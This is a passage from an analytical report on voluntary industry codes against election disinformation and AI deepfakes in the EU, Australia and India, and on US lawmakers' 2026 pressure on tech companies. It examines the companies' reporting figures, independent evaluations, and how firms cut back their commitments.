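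Commitment 15 has no numerical indicator. A company meets its reporting duty by describing its policies, and the word "confirm" allows it to describe policies it already had. The requirement is therefore not much firmer than the Munich accord's "working toward", even though the code makes many precise demands for data elsewhere.

Commitment 20 covers tools that let users check where a picture or video came from and how it was edited. It could have been the code's most useful commitment for synthetic election content, but subscription is optional and Google never subscribed.

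### Three companies and the 2024 European election

The European Parliament election of 6 to 9 June 2024 was the first EU-wide vote after the rewritten code took effect. The companies filed special election chapters with their reports that September.

Google's nearly 300-page *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for January to June 2024 lists signing the Munich accord as the first new measure under Commitment 15. Google was offering one voluntary pledge as evidence that it had kept another. The election chapter also repeats all eight of the accord's steps. The Commitment 15 list includes a framework for severe risks from future AI models and a grant of over $2 million to a research institute in Sofia, neither of which has much to do with election fakes. When asked about its policies against manipulative AI content, Google repeated its answer from the previous report.

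Other entries are more useful because outsiders could check them. Google had required election advertisers in the EU to disclose realistic synthetic content since November 2023, four months before YouTube's rule for creators, and Gemini was refusing some types of election question. By 9 June, YouTube had terminated over 1,000 channels and removed more than 140 videos related to the EU election, over 60% of them before they reached 100 views. Google doesn't say how many of the removed videos were synthetic.

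Meta's election reporting mostly describes what the company did. It gave 23 national election authorities a dedicated channel for reporting content and removed more than 4.4 million ads in EU countries between January and June, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Over 170,000 of those ads, about 4%, broke Meta's misinformation policy. That policy covers false claims of every kind, so AI fakes could account for many of those ads or almost none.

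Meta also changed its approach to AI content during the reporting period. On 5 April it announced that it would label more and remove less, according to a timeline of platform rules by the disinformation research group EU DisinfoLab (2024). Counts of removed AI content that span this change would be hard to interpret, because a drop could reflect the new rule rather than fewer fakes.

TikTok set up a "Mission Control Centre" for the election, according to the Observatory's summary. Greer (2025), TikTok's public policy director in Brussels, reported that the company removed 51,618 synthetic media videos across 30 European countries between July and December 2024, or about 280 a day. This is the closest any of the three came to a direct count of synthetic election content, but the count covers the months after the European vote and isn't limited to politics.

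| Company | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Over 40 million | Displays of YouTube's "altered or synthetic" label on the video player, 30 May to 16 June 2024 | How many videos had the label, and how many should have |
| Meta | Over 170,000 | Ads removed for misinformation, January to June 2024 | How many used AI |
| TikTok | 51,618 | Synthetic media videos removed, July to December 2024 | How many stayed up, and how many concerned elections |

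### Forty million labels, out of how many?

YouTube's figure is the best one to work through, because it covers the election itself and concerns only synthetic or altered content.

YouTube's total of 40 million, like Meta's total for its "AI info" label, counts displays. It covers the prominent labels on the video player, which YouTube used for sensitive topics, and excludes labels that appeared only in a video's description. Elections are only one of those topics, so some of the displays may have been unrelated to the vote.

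The total averages about 2.2 million displays a day over the 18 days. Over the whole period, there was one display for every 11 of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. This is not obviously high or low for a label. If very few synthetic videos on sensitive topics were circulating, it could mean that YouTube labelled nearly all of them.

Google's number doesn't show what share of the viewings YouTube labelled. If viewers in the EU watched such videos 50 million times in those 18 days, the share would be 80%, an excellent result. If they watched them 400 million times, it would be 10%. The number also doesn't show whether the labels were on a few popular videos or on thousands that hardly anyone saw, or how many labels came from uploaders' own disclosures, which were YouTube's main method at the time.

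The guidelines printed at the front of Google's report call for baseline figures to put companies' data in context, such as the "number of pieces of content labelled out of what volume of content". Google gave neither the number of pieces labelled nor the total volume.

YouTube could have supplied more than it did. It must know how many videos carried the label, how often people watched them, and how often people watched election videos overall. It can't know exactly how many synthetic videos went unlabelled, but it could have had reviewers check a random sample of popular election videos and published an estimate with a margin of error.

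The tables for Commitment 14 have the same gap. YouTube gave detailed figures for only four of the tactics on the shared list, and in each of those tables, for every country, the number of channels or videos "identified" equals the number removed. One table, for example, lists 8,701 channels identified and 8,701 removed in Germany. If YouTube had found some violations and left them up, or had found some too late, the two numbers would differ. YouTube most likely counted something as identified only once it had removed it, which would make the "identified" column redundant.

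YouTube used the column meant for prevalence to report what share of its removals each tactic made up, which is a different quantity. A tactic that accounts for 1% of removals could be rare on the service, or common and hard to catch.

### What independent evaluators found

The first academic check of these reports, Mündges and Park's *But did they really?* (2024), examined whether Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had met their reporting obligations in the first round, which they filed in early 2023. A later evaluation for EDMO also included checks of the companies' claims against outside sources and experts' opinions on the value of the companies' work.

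*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) evaluates Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok from January to June 2024. Two reviewers used a fixed grid to score each service's report for completeness, quality and verifiability on eight commitments, which covered media literacy, tools for spotting disinformation, access for researchers and cooperation with fact-checkers. Separately, 91 experts from 25 countries answered a survey between December 2024 and February 2025 about how useful the companies' efforts were.

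| Company | Scores for reporting on eight commitments | Experts on help for users | Experts on help for fact-checkers | Experts on help for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 high, 4 partial, 2 low | Good | Good | Good |
| Meta | 6 partial, 2 low | Mixed | Good | Excellent |
| TikTok | 2 high, 6 partial | Fair | Very poor | Poor |
| Microsoft | 8 low | Poor | Poor | Very poor |

Only 4 of the 32 scores are high. The scores for reporting often differ from the expert ratings, most clearly for TikTok. TikTok scored high for reporting on data access because it documented its application process and published take-up by country, but experts rated its help for researchers as poor. Botan and Meyer point to application procedures so complex that they limit access. Meta's reports were middling, but it got the best rating from researchers.

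The survey results need some caution because the respondents were people who work with EDMO. Meta also announced the end of its US fact-checking programme while the survey was running, which may have influenced some answers about the company. Botan and Meyer describe the companies' efforts as "very limited", although their experts rated 5 of 12 areas good or excellent. EDMO has a seat on the code's task-force, which would give it a reason to favour the code, but the results are not favourable. According to the evaluation, Microsoft's low scores should be read in light of the lower risks of services such as LinkedIn and Bing.

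Neither Commitment 14 nor Commitment 15 was among the eight, which is the more serious limitation for synthetic election content. The closest was Commitment 21, on tools that help users identify disinformation. All four companies used labels, panels or warnings. Meta and TikTok gave some data on how often a warning led users to cancel a share, but no company fully reported whether its labels worked.

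Fact-checkers supply some of the missing evidence. The *CoP Monitor* (2024) from GADMO, the German-Austrian branch of EDMO, compared Meta's and TikTok's promises with real cases of disinformation about the European election and the 2024 state elections in Saxony and Thuringia. Four fact-checking teams (CORRECTIV, dpa, AFP and APA) provided the cases. According to EDMO's summary, the researchers concluded that the platforms were falling short against disinformation despite having announced policies on it. This method suits the question better than reading company reports because it starts from fakes that circulated. It can't produce a success rate, though, since fact-checkers choose which cases to examine and tend to choose the ones that spread.

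Advertising allowed a cleaner test. Just before the June vote, the campaign group Global Witness submitted 16 ads containing false election information aimed at Irish voters. TikTok approved all 16 and YouTube caught 14. X blocked all of them and suspended the group's fake accounts, according to Briefly's *TikTok fails 'disinformation test' before EU vote, study shows*. X had left the code the year before. Sixteen ads in one country are too few to rank the platforms, and the test used false claims, not AI fakes. Still, membership of the code did not predict better screening in this test.

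Some of the best information on AI in the campaign came from signatories that are not platforms. AI Forensics, whose later studies of TikTok and Instagram found few labels, described in its report under the code how French parties used AI-generated images in the 2024 European and legislative campaigns. It searched party websites and accounts on six social networks. The parties published the images themselves, so a policy aimed at anonymous deceivers would not have covered them.

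Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that also signed the code, measured the 16.5% labelling rate for misleading AI-made posts in 2026. The companies' own reports left out proportions of this kind.

### Leaving the code and trimming it

Twitter, one of the five companies whose reports Mündges and Park studied, filed a baseline report in early 2023 and left the code later that year. Nothing in the code prevented this. Twitter was still absent when the Commission and the EU's board of national regulators endorsed the code's new status in February 2025. That month, an EU official likewise said of Meta, "we cannot force them to stay" (quoted by Digital Journal).

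The other large platforms stayed but reduced their commitments. In January 2025, as the code was about to come under the DSA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok submitted new subscription documents. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counted the measures each service had accepted in 2022 and compared them with the new lists. The Berlin-based group monitors online debate around elections and has itself signed the code.

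| Chapter | Measures accepted, 2022 | Measures accepted, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Research access | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Empowering users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Integrity of services, including deepfakes and AI | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| All chapters, including those not shown | 855 | 586 | −31% |

The count treats each service separately, so a measure that both Facebook and Instagram accept counts twice. It also gives a minor technical measure the same weight as an important one. (One of its tables shows LinkedIn with 48 remaining measures, but the chapter figures add up to 51, which is also the number needed to reach the total of 586.)

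Some of the reduction is less damning than it looks. TikTok and Google's advertising business each dropped all 24 of their measures on political ads, on the grounds that they did not allow such ads. Without those 48 measures in either year, the overall fall is about 27%. Democracy Reporting International replied that a ban is still a policy, and that the public needs to know how many banned ads a platform catches and how fast. In Global Witness's test, TikTok approved 16 false election ads despite its ban, which supports that reply.

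The withdrawals from fact-checking are harder to defend. YouTube and LinkedIn each went from 11 measures to none, and Google Search went from 9 to none. Google wrote that complying was not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for YouTube and Search to reduce the risk, which is the code's own test for dropping a measure. Botan and Meyer had given Google high scores on only two commitments, cooperation with fact-checkers and the use of fact-checks in its services, and Google had abandoned both by the time they published. In March 2024 Google had announced €1.5 million for a coalition of fact-checkers covering the European election. The coalition included 46 organisations and produced more than 3,000 articles, so it is difficult to see what had become impracticable ten months after the announcement.

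*Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), called the complete withdrawal by Google, YouTube and LinkedIn "extremely concerning". EFCSN has a financial interest, since it represents organisations that platforms pay for fact-checking and it received Google's €1.5 million. Its concern is still reasonable for synthetic content, because an AI label can't replace a fact-check.

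The platforms formally stayed committed to almost all of the code's promises about AI. LinkedIn, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok stayed signed up to all seven measures in the chapter that includes deepfakes, AI systems and information-sharing. These measures were also among the easiest to meet, particularly Commitment 15, which requires only a description of policies. LinkedIn did drop Commitment 20, on provenance tools, arguing that it would have to develop such tools itself when it preferred to adopt existing ones, such as Content Credentials. Democracy Reporting International disputes that reading of the text. LinkedIn was already using Content Credentials and continued to do fairly well after dropping the commitment, tying for the best result in Indicator's 2026 audit.

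The companies may have cut their commitments because auditors would be able to check them from July 2025. The timing fits this explanation, as does Microsoft's behaviour. It had the worst scores in the EDMO evaluation and cut its commitments for each of its three services by about half. Politics could also explain the cuts, since in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attacked EU rules as "censorship" and aligned himself with the new US administration. But Meta reduced its commitments for Facebook and Instagram by only about 15%, far less than Microsoft or TikTok, and kept nearly all its fact-checking measures, though it noted that it might revisit them. Google's case fits neither explanation well, because it dropped the commitments on which it had scored best.

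Unusually, TikTok said it would keep some of its fact-checking measures only if other companies with similar services did the same. This is rational for a company that fears paying for something its rivals skip, but it also means that each departure from a voluntary code gives the remaining members a reason to follow.

None of these cuts broke the code, which allows signatories to withdraw from commitments if they explain why, as these companies did. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, the DSA requires a platform that stays out of a commitment to show that its alternative works at least as well. The code itself contained no such test until the conversion.

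### What exists because of the code

Defenders of the code can point first to its reports. Before 2022 nobody could look up how many channels YouTube had removed in Latvia for a given tactic. For one tactic, the figure was 767 in the first half of 2024. Botan and Meyer could score four companies on one grid because the companies had answered the same questions. The Brennan Center had to judge the Munich accord's signatories from letters whose length and content each company chose. The code's template also makes the gaps in Google's tables easier to see, because it has a column for the missing number.

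This helps researchers, but it has so far made little difference for synthetic election content, because the commitment on AI has no column for companies to fill in. The measures companies listed under that commitment, such as YouTube's disclosure rule and Google's hidden watermarks, also applied outside Europe, so the code is probably not why they were introduced.

The better argument for the code is that it got its members working together. Before the 2024 vote, they built a Rapid Response System through which fact-checkers and civil society groups could alert platforms to urgent threats to the election and discuss them. Science Feedback's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report calls this system "a key factor" in its decision to monitor the campaign more closely, because the system offered a view into how platforms made decisions. This is direct testimony of the code changing a fact-checker's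 behaviour, though not a platform's.

YouTube received only six notifications through the system during the European election, and Search and Google's advertising services received none. Google took this as a sign that its existing public channels for flagging content were adequate. The low number could equally be because fact-checkers had little time or found more to report on other platforms. Google's account doesn't give the outcome of any of the six notifications.

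## What did voluntary codes in Australia and India achieve?

The Munich accord gave nobody the job of hearing complaints. Australia's Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation has had a complaints committee since October 2021, which has expelled one signatory, X. Signatories to India's 2019 election code instead promised to process certain notices from the election authority within three hours. Both codes cover false or unlawful content in general, so synthetic election content is only one of many kinds they apply to.

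### How the Australian code works

In December 2019, after an inquiry into digital platforms, the Australian government asked the platforms to write a voluntary code. The industry association DIGI launched it on 22 February 2021, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, TikTok, Apple, Adobe and the online marketplace Redbubble adopted it. The government told the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) to oversee the code.

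The Australian code lists 11 "outcomes", of which only two are compulsory. Every signatory must take some measures to reduce the harm from false content and tell the public about them. The optional outcomes include letting users report violations and telling them who paid for political ads. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok accepted all 11 outcomes, Apple seven and Adobe five. Each company also chooses its own measures for meeting the outcomes it accepts.

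Signatories publish a report every year. DIGI appoints an independent reviewer, who writes guidelines for these reports and comments on their quality but does not appear to be responsible for checking the data, according to ACMA's *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024). ACMA assesses the reports and advises the government, but it cannot enforce the code, according to its *Online disinformation and misinformation*.

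### What the regulator found

ACMA has made much the same criticism in five reports. In June 2021 it asked the government for powers to demand information from platforms and, if the voluntary system failed, to enforce industry codes. In July 2023 it wrote that the companies' reports were "not working to provide transparency", according to InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation reports 'not working'*. In its third report, in September 2024, it called the data patchy and concluded that Australians could not be confident that platforms were keeping their commitments.

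That third report is the most useful because ACMA's staff compared the companies' figures from year to year. Meta reported removing 180,000 pieces of content from Australian accounts in 2021, but later described the same 180,000 as a global total. TikTok presented what were probably global figures as Australian ones. Redbubble gave no Australian figures for nine of the ten outcomes it had signed up to, and TikTok gave none for six of its eleven.

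A reader can learn little from removal data such as the figures in ACMA's third report and in the summary of its fourth, *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat disinformation and misinformation* (2025).

| Platform | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91,000 | 9,700 | 350 | The 2022 and 2023 figures appear to cover health misinformation only |
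| YouTube | 2,000 | 20,000 | 5,169 | The 2023 figure also includes spam and scams |
| TikTok | 15,702 | 28,511 | 20,954 | No breakdown by subject for 2023 |
| LinkedIn | 5,602 | 1,540 | 1,259 | No estimate of what it missed |

The tenfold rise in YouTube's figures in 2023 came largely or wholly from a change of definition, which Google did not explain. The steep fall in Meta's figures partly reflects looser rules on COVID-19 claims. Some platforms credited better moderation for the general fall in removals, but fewer removals could equally mean that they were searching less thoroughly.

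TikTok came closest to publishing election figures. It reported removing 132 Australian videos for election misinformation in 2022, a federal election year, or less than 1% of its misinformation removals. It left out this breakdown the next year, when Australians voted in a referendum on an Indigenous "Voice to Parliament".

ACMA also complained that no signatory had set itself performance targets. DIGI's own reviewer agreed and wrote that "improvement of the reporting regime has stalled". In early 2024 ACMA therefore revived work on a common set of measures, drawing on the EU code's indicators. Its consultants, Moonshot, advised that outside checks of the companies' data were essentially infeasible. This is fair for totals such as the number of posts removed, but outsiders can test labelling, as Indicator later did by uploading its own fakes.

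The fourth report found modest progress. Of the 170 datasets in the 2025 company reports, 117 were specific to Australia. Only 27 of those covered three years or more, of which 25 were Microsoft's and none were from Google, Meta or TikTok. ACMA (2025) also reported that support for fact-checking seemed to be stalling. By the fifth report, the number of signatories had fallen to seven, and ACMA was still asking for standard measures and comparable Australian data (Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*).

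### What companies reported on AI

In March 2024 DIGI asked its reviewer to add AI-generated misinformation to the reporting guidelines. In response, Google described YouTube's disclosure rule for creators and a search feature that helps users check where an image came from. Meta and TikTok described their new AI labels, but neither gave data on how well the labels worked.

The mid-2025 reports were similar. DIGI's *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (2025) highlighted new labels and safeguards for AI content, "especially during elections". ACMA's summary mentions that several signatories had joined the Munich accord and that some were adopting Content Credentials. ACMA accepts these as signs that the companies took the threat seriously, although signing the accord was only a promise.

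Reporting once a year is also too slow for elections. The 2025 reports came out a month after the federal election of May 2025, but they covered calendar year 2024 and so did not have to address the election.

### The complaint that succeeded

On 26 September 2023, weeks before the Voice referendum, the campaign group Reset Tech Australia noticed that X had removed the tool that let Australians report political misinformation. The group wrote to X the next day, got no answer, and complained to DIGI on 3 October, according to Reset Tech Australia's *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*.

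The committee treated this as a simple factual matter. The code requires signatories that accept the relevant outcome to let users report violations, and X had stopped doing so. X said it would attend the hearing, then withdrew with less than two hours' notice, citing ill health. It never lodged a defence or answered the committee's questions, Information Age reported. In November the committee found a serious breach, and DIGI removed X as a signatory. The finding concerned only the missing reporting tool, not any particular post, according to iTnews' *X kicked from disinformation code for "serious breach"*.

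Expulsion was the strongest penalty available, and it came after the referendum. As Brookes pointed out in *Musk shtick*, it also released X from its reporting commitments. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2024) concluded that no rules on misinformation now applied to X in Australia. This hindered ACMA after two stabbing attacks in Sydney in April 2024, when it asked platforms how they had handled false claims about the attacks. X met ACMA officials but had not supplied the information by September, although some of the misinformation appeared to have started on X.

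### The complaint that failed

Reset Tech's other complaint was harder to decide. Meta had described in its 2023 report how Facebook labels posts that fact-checkers have found false. Reset Tech collected 152 examples that had no label and asked Meta for a public correction and Australian data. Meta offered to add some explanation to its next report but refused the correction.

The committee dismissed the complaint in April 2024. Its rules allow it to find a breach only if a report is "materially false", and it saw "no convincing evidence" of false statements, InnovationAus reported. It also considered Meta's offer fair and reasonable. Reset Tech Australia replied in its *Statement on our complaint against Meta* that Meta had offered only a few sentences of narrative and none of the data the group wanted.

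The committee's decision is defensible on the evidence it had. Meta reported labelling about nine million pieces of content on Facebook in 2022 and slightly more in 2023. Because nobody outside Meta knew how many posts should have had a label, the 152 misses could have come from a system that nearly always works or from one that misses half of what it should label. The complainant had to prove a failure rate with data that only Meta held, and the committee had no means of obtaining it. Alice Dawkins, Reset Tech's director, concluded that platforms "can say what they like" in their reports. Reset Tech Australia's *Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation Needs More Than Industry Drafted Codes* includes a legal opinion that a report could arguably be misleading under Australian consumer law without breaching the code.

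So the committee could act when a feature disappeared from X, because anyone could see it was gone, but it couldn't test a claim about how well a feature worked on Facebook. It also couldn't test most claims about synthetic content, such as how many fakes a platform labels.

By May 2024 the committee had considered only these two complaints, both from the same group. ACMA thought the number was low, given how worried Australians said they were. One reason may be that DIGI rejects complaints about individual posts. A candidate who finds a faked video of herself has to use the platform's own reporting tool, which X had removed.

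### After the bill failed

The government had planned to back the code with legislation. A draft bill published in June 2023 would have let ACMA demand records from platforms, including those that had not signed the code, and set binding standards if the voluntary system proved inadequate. Technology companies and the Coalition, the main opposition group, resisted it. The plan failed at the end of 2024, leaving the DIGI code as the only instrument on misinformation (UTS, 2025).

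DIGI opened a review of the code the following September. According to a second commentary by UTS, the main question in DIGI's discussion paper was whether to drop misinformation from the code and keep only disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread on purpose. ACMA had pressed the companies to cover both when they wrote the code. The change would matter a great deal for synthetic election content, because whoever makes a fake recording of a candidate is usually spreading disinformation, but most people who pass it on may believe it. Under the narrower code, a platform could say that it had promised to act only against people who spread the recording to deceive, and it often can't tell them from those who believe it.

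The consultation closed on 3 November 2025. As of March 2026, DIGI's *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation Review* (2025) still gave no outcome. The companies have kept reporting, so the code is still in operation, but it has fewer members than in 2025 and its scope is unsettled.

In November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed a law that allows fines of up to 5% of global revenue for internet companies that fail to act against harmful content and features (Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026)). The duties described in the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) concern seriously harmful material and the protection of children, and a faked speech by a candidate does not obviously fall into either category.

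### India's three-hour promise

On 19 March 2019, shortly before a general election, the Election Commission of India met the social media companies and their trade body, the Internet and Mobile Association of India, and urged them to regulate themselves. They presented a "Voluntary Code of Ethics" the next day. *Leap of Faith*, the commission's own history of the election, attributes the code to the commission's "intent and persuasion". The participants included Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter, Google, ShareChat and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

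Some of the wording is as soft as the Munich accord's. The platforms would "endeavour" to give access to election information "where appropriate and keeping in mind the principle of freedom of expression", The Hindu (2019) reported. But they agreed to set up a priority channel for officers named by the commission (The Pioneer), and to process within three hours any reported violations of Section 126 of the Representation of the People Act, which restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before voting ends. The deadline came from the official Sinha Committee, according to Deccan Herald. Sunil Arora, then chief election commissioner, called the code a good beginning but a work in the making (Manupatra (2019)).

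That September the trade body agreed to observe the code in all future elections, so it did not lapse after one campaign as the Munich accord did (Election Commission of India's *Voluntary Code of Ethics* (2019)). The commission's training slides of August 2024, *Social Media fake news and hate speech*, still list the code, and they list fake news and misinformation campaigns as a separate item.

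Whether the three-hour promise applies depends on when someone posts election material and whether it breaks the law, not on how they made it. It would cover a cloned voice urging people to vote for a party on the eve of polling just as it would a typed message. The Slovak recording of 2023 surfaced during a similar silence period, and a priority channel might have helped, at least on the platforms that took part. The three-hour rule would not cover a convincing fake posted a week before the vote.

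### Speed and who asks for it

Compliance with the Indian promise was simpler to measure than any of Australia's 11 outcomes. Each notice has a sender, a time and a reply, so anyone with the log could calculate the share that platforms processed within three hours, without estimating how much unlawful content they had missed. A dispute like the Australian committee's Meta case could not have arisen under the Indian promise, because there would have been little to argue about.

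The commission and the platforms hold the log, though, and the promise does not address whether the notices were justified. "Process" need not mean "remove", and the reference to freedom of expression gives a company grounds to refuse. But three hours is little time to examine a legal claim, and removal is the safest response to an authority that runs the election and can embarrass a company during it. If the commission asked for the removal of a lawful post that criticised its conduct, a platform would meet the deadline by complying at once but miss it by spending a day checking before refusing.

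Australia's code largely avoids this danger because it gives officials no channel for demanding removals and its complaints committee does not consider individual posts. These limits also mean the code gives an election official almost no help with a fake that appears two days before a vote.

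## What happened to the pledges after the 2024 elections?

Australia's code has lost members, but its remaining signatories still report every year. The Munich accord's eight steps applied "through 2024", and its signatories did not extend them or adopt a new text when the year ended.

### How the accord lapsed

The Munich Security Conference, which convenes the accord, held two meetings on it after the main 2024 elections were under way. In November 2024 it brought signatories and senior decision-makers together in Rio de Janeiro. In February 2025, at its annual gathering, it held a roundtable with the Democracy and Culture Foundation, where 25 people from technology companies, government, universities and civil society discussed the accord and "the future of AI, elections and the public sphere". The conference's page on the accord still has the 2024 title and lists the same eight commitments,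 but it doesn't list any decision from either meeting.

The roundtable was too small to have renewed the accord informally. It had 25 places, some of them taken by outsiders, so several of the accord's 27 signatories must have been absent.

The timing was good for a renewal. The Brennan Center published its scores that month and Just Security called for concrete benchmarks, so the companies had proposals to work from. Germany, the host country, elected a new parliament a week after the conference. One plausible reason for the inaction is that AI fakes did less damage in 2024 than people had feared. Another is that the incoming US administration was hostile to content moderation.

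Some politicians still treated the accord as if it were in force. In March 2026 Warner listed it among "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms. The civil society groups that signed the Verified Voting letter that June understood that it was no longer in force, since they asked companies to commit again. They worried that false voting instructions would be easier to believe because changes to election law and redrawn districts had left many voters unsure where and how to vote. An AI-made notice with the wrong polling place would have fallen within the accord's definition if the accord had still applied.

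The expiry left each company's own rules in place, but signatories could then drop a measure without giving reasons. The EU code requires companies to give reasons when they drop one of its measures.

### Meta drops its American fact-checkers

The largest rollback came on 7 January 2025, a week after the accord's steps ended, when Meta announced that it would stop paying outside organisations to check posts in the United States. The programme dated from 2016 and had used more than 90 organisations worldwide, and Meta kept it running in other countries. Mark Zuckerberg had described it to Congress in 2021 as "industry-leading". The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026), a California Democrat whose district includes Meta's headquarters, criticised the changes in detail in a letter to Zuckerberg.

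Meta used to reduce the reach of posts that fact-checkers had found false. Volunteers now write Community Notes on posts, as they do on X, and a note does not reduce a post's reach. Meta also cut back its automated scanning for posts that break its rules. Zuckerberg accepted that the company would catch "less bad stuff" as a result.

Both changes matter for a fake recording of a candidate, because scanning can find a post before anyone reports it, and a fact-checker can phone the campaign and establish that the conversation never took place. Meta kept its AI labels, and Instagram's labelling seems to have improved in 2026. These labels tell users that AI made a picture, but in the United States Meta has given up its main way of telling them that the picture's message is false.

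Mullin and his colleagues also cited internal documents, which NPR reported in May 2025, suggesting that Meta could automate up to 90% of its privacy and integrity risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously checked changes to algorithms and sharing rules for these risks. That figure is an upper limit on what Meta might automate, so it doesn't show how many election-related decisions are now made without human review.

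The evidence for cuts to election staff is weaker. The lawmakers asked Meta for its election headcount and budget in 2020, 2024 and 2026, but had no figures of their own. They recalled earlier visits to Meta's election "war rooms" in Menlo Park and called that work "substantial and effective", but a guided tour is weak evidence of how well it worked. Cuts to researchers' access to data are easier to document, at least in Europe, where the big platforms accepted 39 measures on research access under the EU code in 2025, down from 82.

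### AI companies open war rooms

Other companies strengthened their safeguards instead. YouTube made its AI labels more prominent, X introduced some, and by October 2026 OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from drawing realistic scenes of election fraud.

The AI companies also borrowed the election war room from the platforms, bringing staff from different teams together to watch for trouble around a vote and respond quickly. On election day, Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called them "an old playbook" for the deepfake era and asked whether they were working. Outsiders can't easily tell, because a quiet election could mean that the staff stopped the fakes or that few people made any.

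Dille (2026), in *Tech companies brace for AI-driven election misinformation*, linked the pressure on AI companies to the growing number of Americans who use AI for information. The Munich accord did not address the risk from this use because it left out written answers. The companies' newer election work may therefore go further than their old pledge, although no shared agreement commits them to continue it.

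### Warner's sixteen requests

Senator Mark Warner sent the same letter to 17 companies on 16 March 2026, with six measures for makers of AI and editing tools and ten for platforms. Nine of the companies were Munich signatories, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). The other eight were xAI, Cohere, Midjourney, Canva, Synthesia, Bluesky, Pinterest and Reddit.

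Several of the measures would close gaps in the accord. For example, the accord had excluded models meant mainly for business customers. Warner wanted toolmakers to write marking requirements into their licences, so that a company building a product on someone else's model would also have to mark its output.

Warner also asked toolmakers to open rapid-response channels through which verified news and civil society organisations could use their detection tools. A local reporter with a suspicious recording could then check it with the company whose software might have made it. In 2024 he had complained that companies were neglecting local media, and these channels were a practical remedy.

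The most useful proposal for platforms was a public database of AI-made or manipulated media that broke their rules, particularly election content. Researchers could use it to count the fakes that moderators remove too quickly for platform searches to find, and to check whether a fake removed from one platform was still circulating on another.

Some of the requests in Warner's 2026 letter were weak. He asked platforms only to "consider" requiring visible markers on AI content and publishing their detection tools. He asked no questions and set no deadline, but said he would welcome a public commitment. The Brennan Center could score the replies to the nine questions he asked in 2024, but it could not do the same for a company that ignored the 2026 letter.

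His position had also weakened, from chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2024 to vice chairman, in the minority party, by 2026. He warned of an "abrupt pullback in federal resources", which left companies, states and civil society with more of the work.

### Nine questions for Meta

Mullin and 18 other House Democrats wrote to Zuckerberg on 17 August 2026 and asked for answers by 18 September. They concentrated on one company, so they could be more specific than Warner. Five of their nine questions called for figures:

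- the staff and budget devoted to US elections in 2020, 2024 and 2026
- the average time Meta takes to remove AI-made political posts, for each of its services
- the average response time when election officials report misleading content
- the volume of misinformation that Community Notes flags, compared with the old fact-checking programme
- the amount of content Meta has removed each year since 2023

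Response times would have been the most useful of these. A fake that surfaces two days before a vote does most of its damage quickly, and Meta could calculate how fast it acts without estimating how many fakes it missed. The annual removal totals would have been less useful, because a fall could reflect Meta's January 2025 rule change.

The lawmakers also pointed out that Meta's published plan for the 2026 elections mostly covered paid advertising. They asked what rules applied to deepfakes and cloned voices that users post for free. The question was fair because Meta did not require users to disclose realistic AI images until a month after the midterms. Their question about AI in political ads was weaker because Meta already had disclosure rules for those ads.

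Meta did not respond to a request for comment from the broadcaster KQED, Jackson (2026) reported in *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta’s Content Moderation ‘Inadequate’ Ahead of 2026 Midterms*. It does not appear to have published an answer to the lawmakers either, who had no power to compel one.

Meta did reverse one decision that summer. According to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026), the company launched an AI tool that Mullin described as able to make deepfakes of users without their consent, then withdrew it soon afterwards.

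### The October letter

Two weeks before the midterms, Warner and three other Democrats, Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Jim Himes and Joseph Morelle, wrote to 25 companies. Morelle had also signed the August letter to Meta. Warner told reporters it was a "fairly testy letter", Belmore reported, and accused the companies of breaking their promise to take down or clearly label AI election fakes.

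The senders' other public statements accused the companies of doing worse on election security than they once had, whereas Warner accused them of failing to do what they had promised. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the senders wanted stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. Padilla's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, urged companies to "enhance--not reduce" their election security work.

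The charge that companies broke a promise is harder to support, because the signatories of the Munich accord never promised removal. Eight of the companies Warner wrote to in March had never signed the accord, so if they were also among the 25, he could not hold them to it.

"Backsliding" better describes Meta, which ended US fact-checking, and Google's Gemini, which lost its visible watermark. It doesn't describe YouTube or X. Whether it describes OpenAI depends on the starting date, because the company loosened its image rules in 2025 and tightened some of them in 2026.

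The letter also came too late to change much. A company that took the complaint seriously would have had about 14 days to redesign a label or retrain a filter.

### Two fakes from the midterm campaign

In the week before Warner's March letter, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released AI videos of a sitting senator and of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. The only disclosure the American Prospect found on the Talarico video was the committee's own tiny "AI Generated" notice, which suggests that no platform had added a label where the magazine saw the video. Warner cited the committee's videos in March and Mullin cited the Talarico video in August, and neither mentioned a platform taking it down.

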